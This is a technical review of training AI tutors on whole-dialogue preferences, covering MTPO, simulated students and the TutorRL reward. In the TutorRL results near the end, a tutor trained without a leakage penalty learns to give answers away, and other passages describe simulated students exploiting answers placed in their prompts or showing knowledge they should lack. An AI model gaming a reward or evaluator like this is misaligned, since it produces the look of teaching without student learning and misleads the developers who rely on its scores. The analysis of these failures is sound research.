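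Choosing a style at random is reasonable when raters disagree, but it may work poorly when students differ. If some students do better with examples and others with questions, a good tutor should find out which works for the student it is teaching. The equilibrium policy can do this only if the judge rewards it. The policy is also guaranteed only that no other policy beats it according to the judge, so it can still teach badly if the judge is bad.

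As in ordinary preference training, MTPO adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref. Each player pays its own:

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Here KL measures the distance between two policies' distributions over whole dialogues. It can be computed because the same student answers in both cases, so the probabilities of the student's messages cancel and the distance is the sum, over replies, of the distances between the tutors' choices. Shani and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

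### What a reply is worth

The judge's verdict applies to a whole dialogue, but training has to change the probabilities of single replies. MTPO connects them with a version of the value of a reply, which reinforcement learning calls a Q-function. For a reply y sent in conversation x,

Q(x, y) = the expected value of [P(finished dialogue ≻ π′) − β × the drift penalties from here on],

assuming that the tutor follows policy π for the rest of the conversation. In words, it is the tutor's chance of winning the comparison after sending this reply, less the cost of drifting from the starting model.

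The value depends on an opponent, π′, because without a score, a dialogue can only be judged better or worse than another. MTPO uses the current policy as its own opponent, which is called self-play. The opponent starts from the beginning of the lesson, not from conversation x. So if the tutor is already five turns into an explanation, its finished dialogue may be compared with one that opened with a question, which never happens in per-reply comparisons.

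Suppose, for example, that a tutor opens by asking half the time and by telling half the time. A judge prefers an asking dialogue to a telling one 70% of the time, and two dialogues of the same kind win equally often. Leaving the penalties aside, the values are

Q(ask) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60,

Q(tell) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40.

Their average is 0.50, as it must be when a policy plays itself. Asking has an advantage of +0.10 and telling one of −0.10.

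### The update, term by term

After estimating these values, MTPO computes the new policy as

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(βη) × π_old(y)^(1 − βη) × e^(ηQ(x, y)),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one, and η is a step size. The factor with π_ref pulls the tutor back toward its starting model. The factor with π_old keeps it close to its most recent version, so that one noisy batch of verdicts can't overturn what it has learned. The exponential raises the probability of replies whose dialogues tend to win.

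If β = 0.1 and η = 1 in the example, and the starting model is the 50–50 tutor, the tutor asks 55% of the time after one update and 59% after two. It settles at 88%, where the pull toward the starting model balances the judge's preference for asking. Halving β raises that final rate to 98%. So even with a perfect judge, how closely the tutor follows the judge's preference depends on β.

Real language models have too many possible replies to list, so this version approximates the rule. For each starting point, the current tutor holds two conversations with the simulated student. A preference model takes both endings and estimates the probability that one beats the other. A separate value network learns to predict that result from the conversation so far, and the difference between its prediction and the actual result gives an advantage for each reply. Shani and colleagues leave out the term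 that keeps the tutor close to its previous version because they reason that the pull toward the starting model provides enough stability.

They also test a variant, MTPO-τ, which generates its practice dialogues with a blend of the current tutor and the starting model. A heavily trained tutor may say nearly the same thing every time, and comparing two almost identical lessons reveals little. The blend is more varied, which the researchers conjecture is why MTPO-τ does better, but they didn't test this separately.

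### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the exact rule, not the approximation. With a suitable shrinking step size, the distance between the equilibrium policy and the policy after t updates satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32HQ̄² / (β²(t + 1)),

where H is the number of tutor replies in a dialogue and Q̄ is a limit on the size of the Q-values. The result holds for any preferences, cycles included. It also applies to the latest policy. Many results about games cover only the average of all the policies along the way, and a developer can't easily deploy an average of thousands of language models.

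The theorem assumes that the algorithm stores a separate probability for every reply in every possible conversation and uses exact Q-values. A language model meets neither assumption, because its parameters affect all conversations at once and its Q-values are estimates.

The bound is also very loose at realistic settings. Shani and colleagues trained MTPO with β = 0.005 for 50,000 updates. With those values, H = 10, and an optimistic Q̄ = 1, the bound is 256. But another result in the same paper shows that the untrained starting model is already within 1/(2β) = 100 of the equilibrium, so the theorem guarantees less after 50,000 updates than was known before training. The bound would fall below 100 only after about 128,000 exact updates. MTPO may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

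### The same verdicts with a fixed reward

Multi-turn reinforcement learning from human feedback (multi-turn RLHF) is a simpler way to use conversation-level preferences that keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. It uses pairs of finished dialogues to fit a reward model that scores each dialogue. The tutor then practises with the student, receives the score at the end, and learns by the same update rule, using the score instead of the chance of winning. Shani and colleagues prove a matching convergence result for this version.

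The reward model is fixed before practice begins, so a dialogue gets the same score however good the tutor has become. In MTPO, the same dialogue scores lower as the tutor improves, because it is compared with the tutor's latest dialogues. A dialogue that beat 80% of the early tutor's dialogues might beat only half of the later ones.

This difference is smaller than it may seem, because MTPO's preference model is also trained on a fixed set of comparisons, collected before the tutor's training begins. Self-play updates the opponent but leaves the preference model unchanged. So once the tutor teaches in ways that the data don't contain, both methods rely on a model to extrapolate to unfamiliar dialogues.

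### Lessons with a simulated student

To test the methods, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, a set of simulated lessons on topics such as photosynthesis, foreshadowing and the French Revolution. Unlike most work in this field, it contains almost no mathematics.

Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, playing student and teacher at once. Its prompt gave the student a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and a reaction to being taught any other way, such as becoming rude or anxious. The teacher had a preferred way of teaching and could be stubborn about it. The prompt also specified only a "small chance" that the teacher would succeed, so some of the teachers teach very badly. One insists on lecturing about the periodic table, and when the student says they feel overwhelmed, the teacher replies that it is the student's own fault.

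The researchers fine-tuned two small T5 language models on these conversations, one as teacher and one as student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of lessons that the two models produced together, and the researchers used its choices to train the reward model and the preference model. Gemini's instructions define a good lesson by "key elements other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". These elements are clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation, and a student who feels comfortable asking questions and disagreeing. The experiment therefore measures how pleasant and engaging the lesson looks to Gemini, and no student, real or simulated, takes a post-test.

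Two per-reply baselines used the same kind of judge. In one, Gemini read a partial lesson and two possible replies, and predicted which would lead to the better interaction. In the other, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the finished lessons using the original instructions. They trained tutors on each kind of data, both with an ordinary reward model and with Nash-MD, an earlier method that seeks a Nash equilibrium for single replies.

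In the final comparisons, Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each pairing. "Per-reply RLHF" here is the reward-model tutor trained on Gemini's predictions.

| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against per-reply RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against per-reply RLHF | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |
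| MTPO-τ against the tutor before preference training | 91% | 96% |

The figure is uncertain because the paper contains an error. It lists MTPO-τ as beating per-reply RLHF with probability 0.951 and losing with probability 0.069, which add up to more than one. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has the same numbers. MTPO-τ won by a wide margin whichever number is correct.

At the smaller size, training with a reward model on whole dialogues instead of single replies made little difference. Most of the improvement came with MTPO-τ. Even the 55% may be partly luck, because results varied between training runs. In separate comparisons, with 1,600 conversations per pairing and the smaller model Flan-T5 XL as judge, multi-turn RLHF beat the same baseline 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points across runs.

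The Flan-T5 comparisons test whole-dialogue feedback more fairly because they include single-reply and whole-dialogue versions of both training methods. With reward models, the whole-dialogue version won 60% of the time against the baseline trained on predictions and 59% against the one trained on played-out lessons. With the game-based methods, MTPO-τ won 76% and 73% of the time against the corresponding Nash-MD tutors. Whole-dialogue feedback helped in all four comparisons, but much more when the method also sought an equilibrium.

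Surprisingly, playing each reply out to the end of the lesson didn't help. The reward-model tutor trained on played-out lessons won 48.5% of comparisons with the one trained on Gemini's predictions, practically a tie. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels from played-out lessons become outdated as the tutor changes. Nash-MD also did worse than reward-model training on both kinds of per-reply data, perhaps because it moves further from the starting model to match an inaccurate judge's preferences.

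Cycles probably don't explain MTPO's success here. The eight tutors in the Flan-T5 comparisons can be ranked so that each beats every tutor below it, with MTPO-τ first. Preferences between individual dialogues might still form cycles that disappear in these averages. But the judge was one model with one set of instructions, not a divided population of raters, so there was less reason to expect cycles than in the three-style example. MTPO may have worked better for another reason, such as a preference model generalising better than a reward model.

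Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences the tutors learned from and then graded the tutors. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to match the preferences of a highly capable model rather than a human rater. Their result is good evidence that MTPO learns a judge's preferences over whole conversations, but weak evidence about teaching, particularly because the starting tutors had learned from teachers who mostly fail.

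The method also takes a lot of computation. At the reported speed of about 0.1 steps per second, 50,000 training steps take nearly six days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The full per-reply cycle of Sonkar and colleagues took about 18 GPU-hours, even with larger models. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but live practice with a second model clearly takes much more computation.

### A negotiation with a known price

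Shani and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In Car Dealer, an existing simulated negotiation, one model tries to sell a car to another for as much as possible. Because the sale price is the true reward, the researchers could hide the prices from the algorithm, show it only which of two negotiations was better, and check how much money the dealer made.

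Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the prices, reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 when it received new verdicts during training, and 58.6 when it used a preference model fitted beforehand. Multi-turn RLHF, with a reward model fitted beforehand, reached 53.2. Each figure averages five runs, with a 95% margin of error of 0.2 or 0.3.

So a method trained only on comparisons did about as well as one trained on the real target. MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF is more surprising, because the researchers generated the verdicts from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single score did exist and the reward model's assumption was exactly right. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better because it depends less on which policy produced the training dialogues.

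In tutoring, the counterpart to the sale price is the student's score on a post-test. Researchers could tell the algorithm only which of two dialogues led to the higher score, without revealing the scores themselves, and then check whether the trained tutor raises them. This isn't possible in the Education Dialogue experiment because its lessons end without a test.

### Later uses and alternatives

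Later tutoring work seems to have made more use of Education Dialogue than of MTPO. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Shani, use the simulated lessons to train a teacher that finds out how its student likes to learn. They start from multi-turn RLHF and identify two weaknesses in it. A score at the end of the conversation gives little guidance about early questions, and a tutor can score well on average by suiting the most common kind of student and ignoring the rest.

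Their tutor keeps an estimate of which type of student it is talking to. After each exchange it earns a bonus if the estimate has improved:

bonus = γ × φ(new estimate) − φ(old estimate),

where φ rates the estimate's accuracy and γ is a discount slightly below one. If the tutor asks how the student would like to approach the topic and the answer reveals a love of stories, the question pays off at once, several turns before the lesson is over. A known theorem shows that bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best, although in a conversation of fixed length this also requires the bonuses to cancel out by the end. With simulated students, the method did better than multi-turn RLHF at revealing students' preferences and adapting to them. It still didn't measure what they learned.

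Wu and colleagues object to comparing conversations only once, at the end. Their method also looks for a Nash equilibrium, but it compares two conversations at every step and adds up the results, which gives the model more information about where it went right or wrong. In theory, their algorithm also converges faster. They calculate that reducing the remaining gap to the equilibrium tenfold takes about ten times as many updates with their algorithm and a hundred times as many with MTPO.

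The two partial conversations can have different openings, so the method can compare telling with asking. But the judge again has to rate a lesson before seeing how it ends, so a tutor that tells rather than asks can win most of the early comparisons even if it loses the last one. Wu and colleagues tested their method on general conversations and mathematical reasoning, where early progress may be a better sign of final success than it is in teaching.

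*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* extends the game from two competing policies to many. Multi-turn DPO applies the DPO formula to recorded dialogues, and tutoring studies use it mainly as a baseline. REFUEL compares two continuations of the same partial conversation.

A judge model can also score each dialogue separately instead of comparing dialogues. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a tutor, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that practises with a simulated student. A model twice that size reads the full conversation and awards one point for each of five qualities, which match the categories of Google's LearnLM rubric: managing the student's mental load, encouraging active learning, prompting students to reflect on their own thinking, stimulating curiosity, and adapting to the learner. GRPO then trains the tutor, using the total as the reward.

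Scoring eight dialogues takes eight judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. But the total score can take only six values, from 0 to 5. Once a tutor earns full marks in all eight attempts at a lesson, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, even though a judge comparing two of those attempts could still prefer one.

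## Building the simulated student

Training on whole dialogues needs a student who can answer whatever the tutor writes, which a recorded conversation can't do.

In a recording, the tutor asks the student who wrote 3x − 4 = 18 what the 3 multiplies, and the student answers "the x". If the tutor in training instead suggests trying x = 5 in both expressions, the next line of the recording is still "the x", which makes no sense as an answer. Searching for another recording with the same suggestion rarely helps. Even if tutors could only ask or tell, ten tutor replies would allow 1,024 different sequences, so 1,000 dialogues would contain about one example of each on average.

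Recordings can also mislead about cause and effect. Human tutors probably give the answer more often when a student is already struggling, so giving it could look harmful even where it was the better reply. A simulated student avoids this problem because researchers can try both replies from the same point in the conversation. But in their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on its simulator.

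### Acting confused

The simplest option is to prompt a general-purpose model to act like a confused student. This requires no student data, and the model can respond to anything the tutor writes. But the model can already solve the problem. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox: a model can't lose its ability to use a method on request, so that ability still shapes what it writes as a novice.

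Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *HACHIMI-II* by having a large Qwen model play real students whose test answers the researchers already had. The model gave nearly every student the same ability. Its students were too strong on a Brazilian science exam, where they averaged about 82% and the real students averaged 39%. They were too weak on third-grade mathematics from China, where they averaged about 50% and the real students averaged 83%.

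Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model predict what a particular learner will do next instead of playing that learner. The model can then use its knowledge of the correct solution to work out where the learner will go wrong. One problem asks for the average speed of a student who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. With this method, the model predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real learner did get the problem wrong, while all three role-playing versions gave the correct answer, 12. The method also brought average simulated scores on both tests to within about one percentage point of the real ones, but it needs some record of the learner's earlier work.

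Conversation may make the leakage worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) replayed moments when a simulated third-grader had shown knowledge of subtraction it was supposed to lack. The same model broke its assigned profile again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 70–90% of the time, depending on the format, when also given the earlier conversation. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the cases, since all of them came from conversations in which the model had already slipped. In conversation, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

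### Real messages, real histories, real mistakes

A second option is to fine-tune a model on messages from real students, so that it can learn how briefly they write and how often they get things wrong. However, tutoring conversations with children are scarce and private, and few datasets contain much from any one child.

Researchers can also give the model a profile of a particular student, either invented or drawn from a real student's past work. They can then train a tutor on a varied population of students, which matters if the tutor is supposed to adapt to them.

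The fourth option is a weaker model that tries the problem and makes its own mistakes. Its failures are real, so if it solves the problem after a dialogue, something in the dialogue helped, which makes the result easy to measure. But its mistakes don't necessarily resemble a child's. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models beat the average student at every grade, while weaker ones matched real students only by coincidence. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt worked across subjects and grades.

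In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) create a weaker student by using further training to remove a model's knowledge of chosen concepts. They then study how the model relearns those concepts from tutoring.

### Predicting a student's next message

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. The simulator receives the problem and a real conversation up to the tutor's latest reply, then predicts the student's next message. The researchers compare this prediction with what the student actually said.

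Their data come from Eedi, an online mathematics platform where trained human tutors help middle-school students with multiple-choice problems by chat. They used 1,147 dialogues for training, 382 for tuning and 382 for testing. Seven measures cover three broad aspects of a message:

- Its language: whether the simulated message means something similar to the real one, and how many of the same words it uses.
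- The student's behaviour: whether both messages do the same thing, such as giving an answer or expressing confusion, and whether the simulated message would plausibly have led to the tutor's actual next reply.
- The student's thinking: whether both messages are right or both wrong, whether they contain the same mistake, and whether they change an estimate of the student's knowledge by a similar amount.

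The table shows four of the seven. The "same mistake" column covers only messages in which the real student was wrong.

| Simulated student | Same type of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning about the measures | 58% | 59% | 0.9% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the real dialogue | 51% | 68% | 18.7% | 0.60 |
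| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 57% | 6.6% | 0.74 |
| The same model after DPO | 68% | 58% | 5.3% | 0.74 |

A small fine-tuned model beat much larger prompted ones on most measures. The prompted models did slightly better at matching correctness, but mainly because both they and the real students usually gave right answers. For the last row, the researchers generated four candidate messages at each point, scored them on the seven measures, and applied DPO to the resulting pairs, but this added very little.

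The fine-tuned models also sounded more like students. When a tutor invited a student to enter the answer, the real student wrote "yes", the fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option it would enter. But fine-tuning could make messages too short. After DPO, the model averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real students.

Reproducing mistakes is much harder. Without a summary of how the student behaved in the same dialogue, no method made the real student's mistake more than about 8% of the time. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics checked 190 messages and found similar rates, 6% for the DPO model and 4% for the simple prompt. A perfect score is impossible because a real student might make a different mistake on another day, and nobody knows how high a good simulator could score. Still, even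 providing the summary raised the figure only to 19%.

The simple prompt had the lowest score of all the methods on message type and on both language measures. Scarlatos and colleagues adapted it, with minimal changes, from the prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for the student in their tutor training.

### Adding the student's history

Part of the difficulty may be that the simulator knows nothing about the student before the conversation starts. For *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, collected 1,775 dialogues and 66,705 answers to practice questions from 670 students on a mathematics platform. One model reads a student's last eight answers and last three dialogues and writes a profile. The profile covers what the student has mastered, how this has changed, recurring misconceptions, typical behaviour and writing style. A second model reads the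 profile and the current conversation and writes the student's next message.

The researchers trained both the simulator and the model that writes student profiles. They fine-tuned the simulator on real student messages, then had it write new messages for the same points in the conversations, using profiles of students with noticeably different mastery of the topic. When a new message differed enough from the real one, they used it as the rejected response in a DPO pair. They trained the profile writer with GRPO, giving higher rewards to profiles that made the student's real messages more probable under the simulator. In one case, GPT's original profile reported no recurring misconception, while the trained profile writer described the student's trouble with square numbers.

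On students the models hadn't seen before, the full method matched the type of message 64% of the time, compared with 59% for fine-tuning without history and 50% for GPT-5.4 with the student's history in its prompt. It reproduced 15% of mistakes, compared with 10% and 9% for the other two. History helps, but the best simulator still misses most mistakes. Duan and colleagues tested only single messages within real dialogues, so they don't know how realistic their simulated student remains after ten messages of its own.

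### Differences across a whole dialogue

*How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares complete dialogues. The researchers began with 49 online mathematics sessions between university volunteers and fifth-graders in Yunnan, China. They gave GPT-4o the same problems and the main idea of each tutor's approach, and had it play the tutor, the student and a supervisor who monitored quality.

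In the human sessions, the tutor mostly asked questions and the student gave factual answers. In the simulated sessions, the tutor explained and the student gave a short response such as "yeah" or "okay". Human students generally wrote or spoke very briefly too, but simulated students refused to answer more often.

GPT-4o played both the student and the tutor, so the comparison can't show which one caused the difference. But it suggests that if a simulated student accepts explanations without doing anything with them, the tutor could get little practice during training at handling what a real student says after a question.

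### Sounding, erring and changing like a student

These studies measure different kinds of realism. The easiest to test is whether the simulator sounds like a student. *PEARL* (2026), a tutor-training study, shows evaluators a real and a simulated message written at the same point in a conversation and asks which is real. It treats 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, as the best possible result for the simulator. It is harder to test whether the simulator makes a student's errors, at a realistic rate and for similar reasons. The hardest to test is whether it changes as a student would after a given reply from the tutor, which Adak and colleagues call interventional fidelity.

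Training depends most on the third, because it reinforces differences between replies. Suppose a tutor asks half the time and tells the other half. The table gives invented probabilities that the student later passes a test alone.

| Student | After asking | After telling | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real student | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Writes stiffly and learns too much from everything | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
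| Writes convincingly and recovers after any reply | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Writes convincingly and mostly copies | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The stiff student would fail a realism test, and its scores are 20 points too high, but it gives the tutor exactly the right advantage. The tutor learns either nothing or the wrong thing from the two convincing students.

The simulated student's style and errors still matter, partly because they determine what the tutor practises on. A tutor trained only on full sentences may respond poorly to "idk", and if no simulated student wrongly averages two speeds, the tutor has no chance to learn how to respond to that mistake.

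Evidence about the third property is thin. Scarlatos and colleagues always use the real tutor's reply, so their measures can't show how a student would have responded to a different one. *ParaStudent* (2025) comes a little closer by comparing how real and simulated students engaged with an AI tutor's feedback. On one engagement score, two fine-tuned students were off by an average of 0.13 and 0.22, and prompted GPT-5 was off by 0.21, so fine-tuning didn't guarantee an improvement.

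In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how a simulated student responds to a tutor's guidance separately from how closely it resembles the real student. They fine-tuned a small model on many students' records, then specialised copies of it to 60 individuals in chess, English writing and mathematics. In mathematics, the copies chose the same option as their students 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4. After a tutor's guidance, they corrected 92% of their wrong answers, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4.

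Yang and colleagues treat a higher correction rate as better, but they compare the revised answer with the correct one, not with what the real student did next. A simulated student that accepted every hint at once would score 100%. If real students correct only half of their mistakes after such guidance, a rate of 92% is less realistic than one of 71%. The measure shows that a simulator can be taught, which training requires, but not that it is as hard to teach as a child.

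### Learning that lasts as long as the text

Even a good simulator is limited because the student model's parameters normally stay fixed during the dialogue. If researchers delete the conversation text, the student returns to its initial state.

A simulated student's progress during a lesson differs from a child's learning. The student doesn't forget the first explanation by the end of the lesson, because it can still read every word. It can also copy a method from ten messages ago without having understood it. And because it may have known the method all along, a hint can work just by signalling that it's time to stop acting confused. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in which simulated students with ADHD may become more focused and organised as a conversation goes on, without learning anything, because the underlying model tends to write that way.

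Yuan and colleagues distinguish simulating performance (a student's ability at one moment) from simulating learning (how that ability changes). A simulator can be good enough to estimate how hard a question is and still work poorly for training a tutor. The researchers ask developers to specify what the simulated student knows at each point, where its errors come from and what would change them. In the most demanding of their five levels, the rules for change come from data on how real people learned.

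### How a bad student spoils training

A simulated student that learns too easily makes almost any tutor look good. If the student succeeds in 95% of dialogues whatever the tutor does, then in about 66% of GRPO groups all eight dialogues succeed, and the tutor learns nothing from those groups. The tutor's hints also rarely fail, so it gets little practice at finding another one.

It is harder to spot when a simulated student uses knowledge it shouldn't have. *Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the student the correct answer in its prompt and tells it to try to reach that answer through conversation. In one of the paper's successful examples, the student is calculating feed for a flock of chickens. It keeps answering 140 cups until the tutor repeats a fact from earlier in the conversation, then produces the correct calculation and answer, 20. The reminder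 may have worked, or the student may have used the answer in its prompt. A tutor rewarded for such successes could learn that vague encouragement is enough.

Another weakness of that simulated student is its training data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it on MathDial, where GPT-3.5 plays the students, so it learned from GPT-3.5's simulated students rather than real ones.

The third danger is that the student and the judge share biases. If one model plays the student and a related model grades the dialogue, a style of question that both handle well will score well with both, whether or not it helps children, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Adak and colleagues list this circularity among five recurring hazards, and point out that all five make the tutor look better than it is.

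Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in chess, where an engine can score the student's revised move. They trained one tutor with prompted GPT-5.4 as the student and another with their own simulator, then asked competitive players to rate the advice. The players found no misleading error in 72% of the first tutor's replies and 90% of the second's. Before this training, the tutor scored 76%, so practising with GPT-5.4 may have made it slightly worse.

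This is some of the best evidence that the choice of simulated student affects the tutor, but the comparison isn't clean because the reward based on their own simulator also penalized misdescribing the board. That penalty probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. The difference in how well the advice taught was smaller, 3.31 against 3.08 out of 5, and the whole study used only 74 annotations.

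### Swapping the student

A simple check for shortcuts is to test the trained tutor on a simulated student that wasn't used in training. Shi and colleagues trained a tutor with a simulated student built on Qwen2.5-7B, using a method that scores each reply partly by continuing the dialogue from that point. They then replaced the student with one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Tutor | Success with the training student | Success with the new student |
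|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 75% | 70% |
| Untrained, told to ask guiding questions | 38% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned on example dialogues | 45% | 49% |
| Trained with the simulated student | 63% | 63% |

The trained tutor did equally well with both students, and with the new one it led the fine-tuned baseline by 14 points. This is evidence against the narrowest worry, that the tutor had learned quirks of one Qwen model. The estimate of the lead isn't very precise, though. If this test used 100 problems, as the paper's main tests did, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 28 points.

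The untrained tutor with the ordinary prompt did best with both students, and Shi and colleagues attribute its success to giving answers away. Swapping one student for the other doesn't reveal this, because both can copy an answer. Success here also means solving the original problem during the conversation, so the result doesn't measure what either student could do alone afterwards.

The two students are also both language models of similar size, trained to be helpful, that already know a lot of mathematics. If both give in to hints sooner than a child would, a tutor that relies on this will still pass the check. A different kind of student, such as one fine-tuned on real students' messages, would make the test harder, especially with a different judge.

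Testing the third kind of validity requires real students. Researchers could randomly assign students who have made the same mistake to one of two replies, measure the difference in what they can do later, and compare it with the simulator's prediction. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between success rates of 0.60 and 0.30 would take about 40 students per reply, while detecting one between 0.55 and 0.50 would take more than 1,500 per reply. These estimates cover only one pair of replies to one mistake.

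## Rewarding a finished dialogue: solving the problem without being told the answer

Once researchers have a simulated student, they have to decide what counts as a good dialogue. An obvious test is whether the student can solve the problem at the end. But a tutor can pass by stating the solution, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues added a penalty for dialogues that a judge model rejects as bad teaching. Later papers call their tutor TutorRL, after the name on its model card, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*.

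### One round of practice

The problems come from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept those with a single numerical answer that the student, Llama 3.1 8B, solves alone in 1–60% of 64 attempts. They used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. Most are near the hard end of that range, and the student solves about a quarter of them on average. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, solves 66%. Its prompt doesn't include the solution, so it sometimes has to teach a problem it can't solve itself.

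Each round of training uses 16 problems, with eight dialogues for each. On some problems the student opens with an attempt, and on others the tutor speaks first. The dialogue stops when the tutor ends it or after 16 messages. The student then writes eight complete solutions with the whole dialogue in its prompt, and the judge model reviews the teaching.

Each dialogue gets one main reward, at the end. GRPO uses the rewards from eight dialogues to train the tutor on its own words but not the student's. Small extra rewards encourage correct formatting and ending the conversation promptly.

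A full run made about 300 updates and covered a fifth of the training problems. It took 48 hours on four A100 GPUs, cost roughly $400, and used no human labelling.

### The reward and its penalty

The reward for a dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

Here r_sol is the fraction of the student's eight solutions that are correct, and r_ped is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is therefore r_sol for an accepted dialogue and r_sol − λ for a rejected one.

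The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the dialogue with two different prompts and answers each one twice, and all four verdicts have to be favorable. One prompt covers whether the tutor gave away too much too early, and the other covers style, such as whether the messages are short and the student does most of the talking. Neither covers whether the tutor's mathematics is correct, so only r_sol discourages mistakes.

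Suppose the tutor tells the student the answer in one dialogue. All eight of the student's solutions are then correct, but the judge rejects the dialogue, so its reward is 1 − λ. In another dialogue, the tutor guides the student, who then solves the problem in 60% of attempts. The judge accepts this dialogue, so its reward is 0.6. Telling the student the answer gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.4.

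GRPO makes this threshold sharper than it looks. If the tutor gives the answer in four of the eight dialogues and guides the student in the other four, the kind with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.01. For any one problem, λ therefore mostly determines which kind of dialogue is reinforced, not how strongly. Its effect is more gradual over a whole dataset because the threshold varies between problems. On a hard problem where guiding succeeds only 10% of the time, telling earns more reward on average until λ reaches 0.9.

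Mistakes by the judge also move the threshold. If each of the four verdicts independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a well-guided dialogue, the judge rejects about 19% of such dialogues. Guiding then earns 0.6 − 0.19λ on average, and telling the student the answer earns more until λ reaches about 0.49.

With λ at 1 or above, no rejected dialogue can get a higher reward than an accepted one. But the penalty has no effect when the judge rejects all eight dialogues about a problem, because it lowers every reward by the same amount. Their advantages then depend only on r_sol, and training reinforces whichever dialogues led to the most correct solutions, including those in which the tutor simply told the student the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version that gives every rejected dialogue a reward of −λ, whatever the student could do afterwards, so a group of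 eight rejections has no effect on the tutor.

### Results at six penalties

The table shows results on the 500 test problems. The gain is the percentage-point rise in the student's solve rate from before the dialogue to after it. A different judge, Gemma 3 27B, decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution. The teaching score comes from a reward model that wasn't used in training.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate | Dialogues with leakage | Teaching score |
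|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give answers away. One of its dialogues opens with a complete worked solution. The student's solve rate rose to about 60%, close to the tutor's own 66%, which is roughly the highest rate a tutor can produce by giving the student answers.

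The result at λ = 1.5 is more encouraging, since the tutor kept nearly 60% of that gain while leaking the answer in only 5.4% of dialogues. The leakage rate depends heavily on the judge and the test conditions, though, and Macina and colleagues later measured 83% for the released model.

The trend isn't smooth. When the penalty λ went from 0.75 to 1.0, leakage rose from 10.6% to 18.4% and the student gained slightly less. With 500 test dialogues, random variation in the test problems is unlikely to explain so large a jump. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, because the paper reports only one model for each setting. A developer who wants a particular balance would probably need to train several tutors and pick one, which is feasible because training costs little.

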